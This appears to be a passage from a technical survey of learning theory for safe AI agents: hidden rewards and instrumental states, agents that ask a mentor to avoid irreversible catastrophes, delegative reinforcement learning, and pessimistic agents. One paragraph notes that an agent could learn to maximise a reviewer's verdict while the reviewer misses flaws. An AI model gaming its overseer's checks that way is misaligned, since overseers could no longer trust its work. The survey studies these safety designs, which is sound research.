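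With the three doors, an agent that always takes the middle one loses 0.9 per round if the left door hides the chest, or 900,000 over a million rounds, and more experience never reduces the loss per round. If the left door hides a snake, choosing it yields 10.1 less than taking the gold. An agent that maximised its average reward would choose the left door only if the probability of a chest were above 10.1/11, or about 92%. The minimax rule therefore makes the same choice as maximising average reward unless the designer has strong evidence that the hidden option is good, and an agent following the rule cannot use such evidence.

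The rule also depends heavily on the lowest reward the designer considers possible. Suppose the agent can either take gold worth 0.1 or cross one invisible cell to reach a chest worth 1. Ignoring discounting, it crosses only if the assumed minimum for that cell is above −0.9. If the designer assumes −10 for every invisible cell because snakes exist somewhere in the environment, the agent never crosses, even if no snake could be in that cell.

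Extending the monitor can work better than adjusting the agent's caution. If there is only a 10% chance of a chest behind the left door, finding out what is there gains an average of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per round, or 90,000 over a million rounds. The agent can't learn this by exploring, but an owner who installs a camera needs to look only once, provided the contents don't change.

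## Rewards that an experiment can reveal

In the monitored processes that Parisi and colleagues studied, something outside the agent shows it a number. An agent may also care about something that nobody measures for it, in which case it has to run a test and infer the reward from the results. Kosoy (2019) studied this case in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. In one of her examples, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to a charity that prevents malaria in Africa. She never sees the person whose life she saves, but in principle someone could check whether that person is alive and well. Such checks may be burdensome, as when an AI system has to interrupt a person to ask how well it is doing.

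### Two hypotheses that no observation can separate

No test can reveal certain hidden rewards. In Kosoy's example, an agent chooses action a₊ or a₋ in every round. One action puts the world in a good state, with a reward of 1, and the other in a bad state, with a reward of 0. Under hypothesis H₊ the good action is a₊, and under H₋ it is a₋. The agent gets the same observation whatever happens.

An action's effect doesn't depend on the state before it, so the example translates directly into a partial monitoring game whose loss is 1 minus the reward. The translation is a short derivation, not a published result.

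| Action | H₊ is true | H₋ is true |
|---|---|---|
| a₊ | loss 0, sees nothing | loss 1, sees nothing |
| a₋ | loss 1, sees nothing | loss 0, sees nothing |

The two actions are neighbours, and neither produces an informative symbol, so the game is hopeless. Whatever the agent does, it loses at least 0.5 per round on average under one of the hypotheses.

The agent in this example knows the value of each state and can reverse any choice in the next round. Its only problem is that it can't find out which state it is in.

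### How averaging hides the regret

A designer might try to remove the hidden reward by replacing it with its expected value given everything the agent has observed. If H₊ and H₋ are equally likely, every state the agent reaches is then worth ½. The replacement does not change any policy's expected total reward, so an agent that maximises this total has no reason to behave differently.

The regret does change. Kosoy uses Bayesian regret, which compares the agent with a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start, and averages the gap over the agent's prior beliefs. Suppose that the starting state is worth ½ and that γ, the discount on each further step, is 0.99:

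| | Hidden reward | Expected value in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of any policy | 50 | 50 |
| Average total of the reference agent | 99.5 | 50 |
| Bayesian regret | 49.5 | 0 |

After the replacement, an agent that has learned nothing has no regret. The reference agent still knows how the observations arise, but its reward no longer reflects what it knows about the hidden state.

Kosoy returned to the problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She argues that an expected value averages over many possible universes, while a guarantee about learning should hold in the particular universe the agent inhabits. Replacing the reward with its expected value also makes it impossible to say whether two agents with different sensors have the same goals, because each agent's reward becomes a function of its own observations.

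### States as predictions

The good and bad states in the example have different rewards but behave identically. Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to instrumental states. An instrumental state consists only of the probability of each next observation, for every action the agent might take and every history that might come before it. Situations that no experiment could tell apart, even statistically, are the same instrumental state. The good and bad states share an instrumental state, so a reward function on instrumental states can't give them different values.

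The formal definition builds up one step at a time. The set IS₀, which looks zero steps ahead, contains a single point. An element of ISₙ₊₁ assigns to each action a probability distribution over observations, and to each observation that can occur an element of ISₙ. The set IS_ω, the limit of this sequence, covers an unlimited number of steps. An instrumental reward function u assigns a number to each element of IS_ω and meets two conditions:

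- It is continuous, so behaviour far enough in the future has almost no effect on the reward.
- It is affine, which means that u(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p·u(μ) + (1 − p)·u(ν) for any states μ and ν and any probability p.

An agent that is in μ with probability p and otherwise in ν faces the mixture pμ + (1 − p)ν. No experiment can distinguish the mixture from this lottery between μ and ν, so a reward function that assigned different values to them would again depend on something unobservable.

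An invented example shows what the second condition excludes. Two envelopes each contain a red or a black card, and opening one burns the other, so the agent never sees both cards.

| Lottery over the contents | Chance of red in either envelope | Average share of red cards | Chance that the colours match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both red or both black, with equal odds | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| One of each, in either order with equal odds | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

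Both lotteries produce the same observations whichever envelope the agent opens, so they are the same instrumental state. The share of red cards can serve as an instrumental reward, but a reward that depends on whether the colours match can't, because it would need two different values for that one state.

### Every instrumental reward has an experiment

Kosoy's main theorem connects these rewards with tests. An experiment is a policy that can also choose to stop, and that stops eventually with probability 1 in every environment. When it stops, the agent computes a score r(h) from the record h of its actions and observations. The theorem states that a reward function is instrumental exactly when some experiment and some bounded score satisfy

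u(μ) = expected value of r(h), when the experiment starts in state μ.

To estimate the share of red cards, the agent opens one envelope at random and scores 1 for red and 0 for black. If one of the two cards is red, the score averages ½, which is the correct share.

The proof that every instrumental reward has such an experiment relies on continuity. Kosoy writes u as an approximation that depends on a limited number of steps, plus a series of ever smaller corrections that depend on more steps. The agent picks one of these terms at random, runs the finite experiment that measures it, and scales the score to compensate for the random choice. It seldom has to run a long experiment, because the corrections that need one are small. For rewards between 0 and 1, scores between −2 and 2 are enough.

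The score estimates the reward of the state in which the experiment began, even if the experiment destroys that state. Kosoy illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to have paperclips. It uses levers to control manipulators that shape scrap metal inside a closed box, where a few mice run around and cause damage. The sounds from the box give only hints about the results. The machine can open a shutter and look inside, but this makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruin whatever they had made. It therefore has to look occasionally to learn which lever movements produce paperclips, and keep the shutter closed the rest of the time so that it doesn't ruin them.

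In the terms of partial monitoring, r is a witness function for the reward itself. This comparison is a short derivation, not a published theorem. Global observability is a weaker condition, since it requires witness functions only for loss differences between neighbours. Suppose part of the reward depends on a hidden event that the agent can't influence. The total reward is then not instrumental, but the hidden part is the same for every policy, so it cancels out of the regret. An instrumental reward is therefore sufficient for learning under the conditions below, but not always necessary.

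By the theorem, any terminating test with a bounded score defines an instrumental reward, even if the test doesn't measure what the designer intended. Asking a reviewer to inspect the work and recording the verdict is one such test. This is a problem for oversight, because the agent can learn to maximise the verdict even if the reviewer misses certain flaws.

### How fast the agent can learn

Kosoy's regret bound applies to a Markov decision process in which the agent can see the current state, but the reward can still be hidden. In her example, a robot sorts gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can see which metal each ball is made of but doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it has to test a ball to find out whether it has sorted correctly.

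As γ approaches 1, the Bayesian regret is at most a universal constant times

∛[(τ + t_est) · (D_MB + 1) · (D_RVO + 1) · (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ))]

The quantities in the bound are:

- t_est, the expected duration of the reward experiment in the worst case. Kosoy proves that this can be finite if the influence of later steps on the reward shrinks geometrically.
- τ, the bias span, which is the largest difference in total future reward between two starting states.
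- D_MB, the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension of the class of possible reward functions, which measures how quickly the number of distinguishable functions grows as the precision increases.
- D_RVO, the Russo–Van Roy–Osband dimension of the same class. Roughly, this is the length of the longest list of states in which the rewards of the earlier states never settle the reward of the next.

Kosoy introduced both dimensions in this form in an earlier essay, *Dimensional regret without resets*. If the robot is unsure only about which metal is heavier, there are two possible reward functions. Then D_MB is 0 and D_RVO is at most 1, regardless of the number of balls and bins.

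The cube root corresponds to the rate for hard games. Kosoy multiplies all totals by 1 − γ, so her regret is an average per round. A discount of γ corresponds to about T = 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so multiplying the bound by T gives total regret of order T^(2/3) · (ln T)^(1/3). The earlier essay, which covers visible rewards, has a square root instead of the cube root, so its total regret is of order √(T ln T). Over a million rounds, ignoring all other factors, the total is about 24,000 with the cube root and 3,700 with the square root.

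The algorithm behind the bound adapts posterior sampling, which is another name for Thompson sampling:

1. The agent draws one hypothesis about the environment from its current beliefs.
2. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a random number of steps between 1 and 2M − 1, which averages M.
3. It runs the reward experiment on the state it has reached.
4. It updates its beliefs and starts again.

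The random length spreads the tests over the states the agent visits. With a fixed length, an agent that moved in a regular cycle might test the same state every time.

The exponent comes from the same trade-off as in the game with a fee for seeing rewards. Each experiment takes up to t_est steps on average and may leave the agent in a poor state, which adds at most τ to its regret, so k = τ + t_est replaces the fee. By a rough calculation, regret is then about k^(1/3) · T^(2/3), with one experiment every k^(2/3) · T^(1/3) rounds. If k is eight times as large, the agent experiments a quarter as often and its regret doubles.

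Kosoy notes that the fee model of Krueger and colleagues is a special case of her setting in which the experiment is instantaneous and has a fixed cost. The lower bound that Tucker and colleagues later proved for that model therefore rules out a better regret exponent in the worst case. Average regret may still grow more slowly for some prior beliefs.

*A Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) obtains regret of order √T when the reward depends on a person's hidden internal state, which shows that a hidden state alone doesn't force the slower rate. In the paper's model, the person gives numerical feedback during the interaction, so the agent doesn't have to stop working to run a test.

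Kosoy warns that her bound keeps only the term that dominates as γ approaches 1. It omits a term of order √(T ln T) that comes from learning how actions change the state. The coefficient of the omitted term can be enormous in a realistic model, because the number of states may be exponentially large. That term could therefore be the larger one for most of an agent's practical lifetime.

### What the bound leaves out

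The bound applies only when τ is finite, which means that the agent can recover from any state and earn the same average reward in the long run. It does not cover environments with irreversible losses, such as one where an experiment might break the only scale. Learning hidden rewards thus requires both an environment without traps and a way to test the reward, since the example with H₊ and H₋ has no traps and is still unlearnable.

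The agent's own destruction is a special problem. Kosoy imagines a robot bodyguard that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. If the model represents the robot's destruction as one observation that repeats forever, all the ways of being destroyed lead to the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The robot then can't prefer a sacrifice that saves the person to one that doesn't. Kosoy considers a model in which the agent keeps receiving observations after its destruction but can no longer affect anything, and calls it "a very fragile construct". She thinks a more promising approach is to combine her rewards with delegative reinforcement learning, in which an advisor steers the agent past traps, but she didn't prove a result for the combination.

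The theorem also assumes that the agent always sees the current state. That excludes the paperclip machine, which can't see the metal while the shutter is closed. Kosoy left hidden states to later work because of the technical difficulty.

To use the theory, a designer must also write down a reward for every possible instrumental state. People usually think in terms of a particular model of the world, such as one with balls, bins and weights. That model fixes the rewards of only some instrumental states, and there are many ways to extend them to the rest. Kosoy suggests choosing the extension with the shortest description, measured by the length of a program that runs the experiment and computes the score, but leaves the details open.

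### Hidden rewards after 2019

The 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, instead defines a hidden reward as a function of the states in the designer's model. A translation map connects these states to the more detailed states of the real environment. This makes rewards easy to specify but allows the unlearnable example again, because the designer may reward differences that no observation reveals. Kosoy notes that partial monitoring already has a complete classification for problems without states, and proposes extending it to agents whose actions change the world. She lists this extension as an open direction, along with the question of which hidden rewards an experiment can estimate.

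She also asks that the designer's model not restrict what the agent can observe, since nothing guarantees that the world fits the categories someone used to express a goal. At first she didn't know whether a finite model could meet this requirement and still support a learnable reward that is truly hidden. A later note in the overview describes a way to construct many examples, some of them finite.

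The 2019 bound also makes the demanding assumption that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) weakens this kind of assumption. Each hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to each decision, and the environment may pick any distribution from that set in each round, even in response to the agent's earlier actions. A hypothesis can then be right about some features of the world and leave the others unspecified.

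## Asking a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

If each error loses one unit, regret of order √T allows about a thousand errors over a million rounds, which is a good result for a mail filter. If the learner instead controls a surgical robot, and each error has a 1% chance of killing a patient, the chance of making a thousand errors without a death is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The regret bound holds in both cases because regret analysis assumes the learner can make up for any loss later.

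Most learning algorithms find out what an action does by trying it. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example of how this fails. One action earns 1 in every round. The other leads to a trap, a state in which all later rewards are 0 whatever the agent does. The agent doesn't know which action is which. Trying one would reveal this, but if it leads to the trap, the agent can't recover. In one of the two possible worlds, its regret is therefore proportional to the number of rounds, T.

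Theorists usually assume that there are no traps, or that the agent regularly returns to its starting point. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that, by that measure, an agent stuck in a trap counts as a success, since no action there is better than any other.

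The agent could instead ask someone who already knows what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows when asking is enough.

### Payoffs that are chances of survival

In this model, the agent sees an input x in each round, such as a scan or a traffic situation. It either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The mentor's action then counts as the agent's own. The payoff μ_t(x, a) is the probability that action a causes no catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error.

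The product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all T rounds. Regret therefore compares two products instead of two sums:

R_T = Π_t μ_t(x_t, m(x_t)) − Π_t μ_t(x_t, a_t)

Here m(x) is the mentor's action for input x. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the expected regret equals the probability that the agent causes a catastrophe.

The agent never observes a payoff, just as people see whether an accident happened but not how likely it was. The agent's only information is what the mentor does when asked, so its behaviour can't depend on the payoffs. Any guarantee therefore holds simultaneously for every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

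The agent's regret is measured against the mentor, who may be fallible. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.5 over the whole period, an agent with a regret of 0.01 causes one with probability 0.51. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon the application if none exists.

### Why total risk has to vanish

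In ordinary online learning, it is enough for average regret per round to approach zero. The next table shows why this is too weak when mistakes cannot be undone. It gives an agent's chance of surviving all T rounds if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent adds the same small risk in every round.

| Rounds T | Risk per round 1/√T | Risk per round 1/T | Risk per round 1/T^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
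| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 99.9% |

The average risk goes to zero in all three columns. In the first, the total risk grows as √T and a catastrophe becomes certain. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total risk to go to zero too, which happens only in the last column.

Total risk can fall as the number of rounds, T, rises, even though each round can only add to it. This is because the agent knows T in advance and sets its level of caution accordingly. An agent that will run for a million rounds takes smaller risks from the first round than one that will run for a hundred.

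### What differs from ordinary partial monitoring

The following comparison is a short derivation, not a published theorem. If the loss is the chance of a catastrophe, asking adds no loss relative to the mentor, so an agent that always asks has zero regret. This resembles the spam-filter game with free questions, which is trivial. The difficulty comes from also requiring the number of questions to grow more slowly than T, a requirement that isn't part of L.

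A designer could instead penalize each question, but would then have to set the penalty as a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe. The 2025 paper keeps the two goals separate because it is unclear how to choose that fraction.

The mentor also gives a different kind of feedback. Its answer names an action but doesn't show how much safer that action is than the others, whereas a witness function turns symbols into an estimate of a loss difference. The agent therefore can't discover that the mentor is wrong. In the routing game, a fallible strong model made learning hopeless because the benchmark was the right answer, but here the benchmark includes the mentor's mistakes, so the agent can still match it.

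### Local generalisation

An agent that asks only sometimes has to apply old answers to new inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume local generalisation, which means that there is a constant λ such that, for all inputs x and x′ and every round t,

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ λ · (distance between x and x′)

If the agent faces x, copying what the mentor did for x′ lowers its chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most λ times the distance between x and x′, compared with asking. With λ = 1 and inputs 0.001 apart, copying adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

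If the mentor always picks the safest action, local generalisation follows from the more familiar assumption that no action's safety changes by more than λ per unit of distance. Between x′ and x, the action the mentor picked at x′ can become less safe by at most λ times the distance, while another action can become safer by at most the same amount. Local generalisation therefore holds with 2λ in place of λ.

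Whether the assumption is plausible depends on how the designer measures distance. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalisation could fail for an encoding that treats size as a single number, and a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. In an invented example, two computer commands may differ by only one space, but the first deletes a temporary folder and the second deletes a whole disk. An agent that measured distance by spelling would approve the second because its mentor had approved the first.

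The agent doesn't have to know λ or the full encoding, only the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant one it has asked about. This is still a large demand, because the distance has to reflect danger. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. A sharp jump in risk also makes λ large, and the regret bounds grow in proportion to λ.

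Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without local generalisation, an agent that asks rarely can't avoid catastrophe even if the mentor's policy is simple. In their construction, any departure from the mentor's action is immediately fatal, and the mentor takes action 1 on one short interval of inputs and action 0 everywhere else. With a million random inputs, 1,000 questions and about 31,600 possible intervals, the agent has at most about a 3% chance of asking about the right interval. Otherwise it will almost certainly make a mistake there or choose action 1 in the wrong place.

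### Why asking rarely can be fatal

Local generalisation alone isn't enough either. The first main theorem states that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1. The agent is then nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

In the proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the environment divides this range into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and becomes safe towards both ends. Because both actions are safe at the boundaries, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An answer about one section therefore gives no information about the others.

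To see how small risks add up, suppose that λ = 1 and that there are a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 2,000 sections.

- The agent has no answer for at least 1,000 sections, which receive about 500,000 of the inputs.
- It can only guess in those sections, so it takes the wrong action about 250,000 times.
- A wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability 1/8,000 on average, so the agent would expect about 31 catastrophes if it could continue after each one.

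The chance of surviving is about e^(−31), or three in a hundred trillion.

The environment has to choose a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about all of them. With as many sections as rounds, each wrong guess would do so little harm that the agent would keep a fair chance of survival. A suitable number exists whenever questions become rare. The proof also needs a mentor whose policy can switch actions an unlimited number of times as T grows, which the assumptions of the positive result rule out.

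### An agent that asks about unfamiliar inputs

The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple in one of two senses. Either the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the mistakes an adversary can force, as in apple tasting, or it has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth.

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions. A class of thresholds, which take the first action below some value and the second above it, has VC dimension 1 because no threshold can take the second action on the lower of two inputs and the first on the higher. Inputs are smooth if the adversary chooses a distribution for each input rather than the input itself, and that distribution makes no set of inputs more than 1/σ times as likely as the uniform distribution does.

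Before the first round, the agent replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it and gives each policy equal weight. Each round then runs as follows.

1. With a small probability p, the agent asks the mentor whatever the input is. It lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. If it hasn't asked, it draws a policy at random in proportion to the weights and notes the action that this policy proposes.
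3. It looks for the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If that input is too far away, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The first two steps are a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm for learning from a list of policies. They limit how often the proposed action differs from the mentor's. The last two steps limit the damage when the actions differ, because the agent acts without asking only if the mentor has already chosen the proposed action for a similar input.

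With one-dimensional inputs between 0 and 1 and a million rounds, the theorem sets p to 0.1 and the largest acceptable distance to 0.0001. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the agent then disagrees with the mentor about 100 times. Each disagreement adds a risk of at most 0.0001λ, for a total of about 0.01λ at most. The agent asks roughly 100,000 questions in the first step and roughly 10,000 because of unfamiliar inputs.

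For n-dimensional inputs, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. The table ignores constants and sets λ to 1.

| Dimensions n | Added risk over 1,000,000 rounds | Share of rounds with a question | Rounds before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | 10^20 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 10^84 |

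The agent has to ask so much because the number of points needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension, and a realistic description of a patient or a road has far more than ten dimensions. The theorem shows that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient, but its bounds don't show that this would happen in a practical amount of time.

The bounds above are for two actions. With more than two, the agent runs one copy of the algorithm per action, and each copy predicts whether the mentor would take that action. This multiplies regret and the number of questions by at most the number of actions.

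### Frequent mistakes that do little harm

Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that avoiding catastrophe with a mentor is no harder than ordinary online learning. It is easier in at least one case, learning a threshold. Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, so in the ordinary model an adversary can make the learner wrong every time by choosing inputs ever closer to the threshold. Under local generalisation, both actions are almost equally safe near the threshold, so these mistakes hardly matter.

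A second algorithm uses this for one-dimensional inputs. It divides the range into g small intervals, asks the mentor once in each interval that receives an input, and reuses the answer for later inputs in that interval. After an interval has received T/g inputs, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again where necessary. If the mentor's policy consists of at most k segments with one action each, total regret is at most 2λkT/g².

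For inputs between 0 and 1, the algorithm asks at most 5g questions. With a threshold (k = 2), λ = 1, a million rounds and g = 31,600, the added risk is at most 0.4%, and the agent asks in at most 16% of rounds. These figures include all constants. It is still unknown whether every class with a finite VC dimension can be learned this way when an adversary picks the exact inputs.

### When actions have lasting consequences

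In the 2024 model, regret compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so an action that isn't itself catastrophic but leads to worse situations later doesn't count against the agent. The 2024 paper ends with the question of whether an agent could also earn high rewards in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no second attempt.

The 2025 paper answers yes. It compares the total rewards that the mentor and the agent earn when each acts separately from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 forever and the agent reaches one that gives 0 forever, the agent's regret is T − 1. The state space can be infinite, so the agent may never see the same state twice.

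The agent again asks the mentor at random and when an input is unfamiliar. Local generalisation now applies to the effects of actions. If the current state is similar to one where the mentor acted earlier, copying that action must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states as asking again.

The proof relies on the agent never seeing payoffs. The agent's guarantee against catastrophe therefore holds for every suitable payoff function at once, including those that measure the chance of moving into any given set of states. If the total regret in the catastrophe model is at most R, the agent's chance of being in any set of states stays within R of the mentor's. The agent then loses at most R per round from being in worse states, or TR over T rounds. Taking worse actions in those states adds a smaller loss.

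The 2025 paper chooses its parameters so that R is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). Both the regret in rewards and the number of questions are then of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. With one dimension and a million rounds, each is about 31,600, or 3.2% of the rounds. The catastrophe risk is 0.032, compared with 0.01 for the 2024 algorithm, which asks three times as many questions. With ten dimensions, the regret in rewards is about 530,000 out of a possible million.

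Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for infinitely many states, but they say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm assumes that the agent sees the full state and knows the class that contains the mentor's policy. It also learns only by asking the mentor questions, and starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number it needs to ask. The model leaves out the way people can learn from near misses, for example by becoming more careful about food after serious food poisoning.

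### An advisor who only has to be sane

An agent that copies its mentor cannot aim to do better than the mentor. In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy instead compares the agent with the optimal policy, although the advisor may be far from optimal. The agent can delegate any action to the advisor and then sees the advisor's action and the resulting state. Unlike the agents above, it also sees its rewards.

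The advisor must be ε-sane, meaning that they never take an action that enters a trap and that in every state they take an optimal action with probability above ε. In a bandit game, where nothing is irreversible, even an advisor who acts at random is sane if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to such an advisor would earn only the average reward, so the agent has to do more than imitate the advisor.

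The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour.

Like the agent in Kosoy's paper on hidden rewards, this agent uses posterior sampling, but it checks each action before taking it. It also discards hypotheses that have become too improbable. If every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking the action, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor.

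Total regret is of order T^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4), where T = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective number of rounds. For a million rounds, T^(1/4) is about 32. These rates don't depend on the dimension of the input, but they assume finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. The worst-case regret bound also grows at least as fast as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, that factor is 1,000, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds about 10^12, even ignoring all other factors.

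Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, published an early version of this result. In a still earlier version, only the advisor could see the reward. That version achieved regret of order T^(2/3), but the optimal action had to be the advisor's most likely choice. The 2017 essay also allows corrupt states, in which neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable, provided the advisor never leads the agent into them. Kosoy considered this requirement unrealistic for human advisors. The requirement also prevents the model from describing an AI system whose purpose is to avert catastrophes, because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid all of them.

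### A pessimist that respects precedent

Designers may not be able to list every catastrophe they want to avoid. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this problem with an agent that is cautious about anything new. The agent assigns probabilities to a countable set of world-models. These models can depend on the whole history and don't need states that repeat.

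In each round, the agent selects its most probable models, adding them until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. This is similar to pessimism about rewards an agent can never see, but it applies to everything the agent is unsure of.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also needs a mentor. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero.

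Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action. Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true world-model. The number c is the initial belief in a false model divided by w, where the false model agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

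Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can make the false model less credible relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the false model stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds another plan or asks the mentor, without the designers having to describe E.

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first would help, because it raises the agent's belief in the true model. The theorem also applies to harmless and useful events, since the agent has no independent way to tell them from disasters.

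Even so, the agent can do better than its mentor. Suppose heads earns 1, tails earns ½, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

The performance guarantee has no convergence rate, so it gives no bound on how long the agent takes to meet it. It also compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current situation, which may already be a trap. Protection against traps comes from the safety theorem and from a mentor who avoids them. Running the agent is also computationally intractable except with very simple sets of models.

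### What each agent needs from its advisor

| Agent | Advisor | Other main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) | follows a fixed policy from a known, simple class | local generalisation of safety | total added risk approaches zero |
| Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) | the same | local generalisation of the effects of actions | average reward approaches the mentor's |
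| Kosoy (2019) | never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | average reward approaches the optimum |
| Cohen and Hutter (2020) | follows a policy that the agent considers possible | a countable set of world-models that includes the truth | value at least approaches the mentor's, and the agent probably causes no unprecedented event |

Kosoy's agent achieves the most because its guarantee requires an advisor who is safe in every state and a list of hypotheses that includes the truth. The two agents that rely on local generalisation don't have to reason about whole worlds, but they need a reliable measure of similarity. If the mentor is unsafe, the guarantees for the 2024 agent and the pessimist still formally hold but offer little protection, because the mentor may cause the catastrophe.

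In all four designs, the mentor shows what to do instead of judging the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor who would never cause a complicated failure by accident may still not recognise the sequence of actions that leads to it. A mentor who takes over is therefore safer than one who only approves or vetoes. But the mentor must then act well in situations the agent has created, which may be unlike any the mentor would have reached alone.
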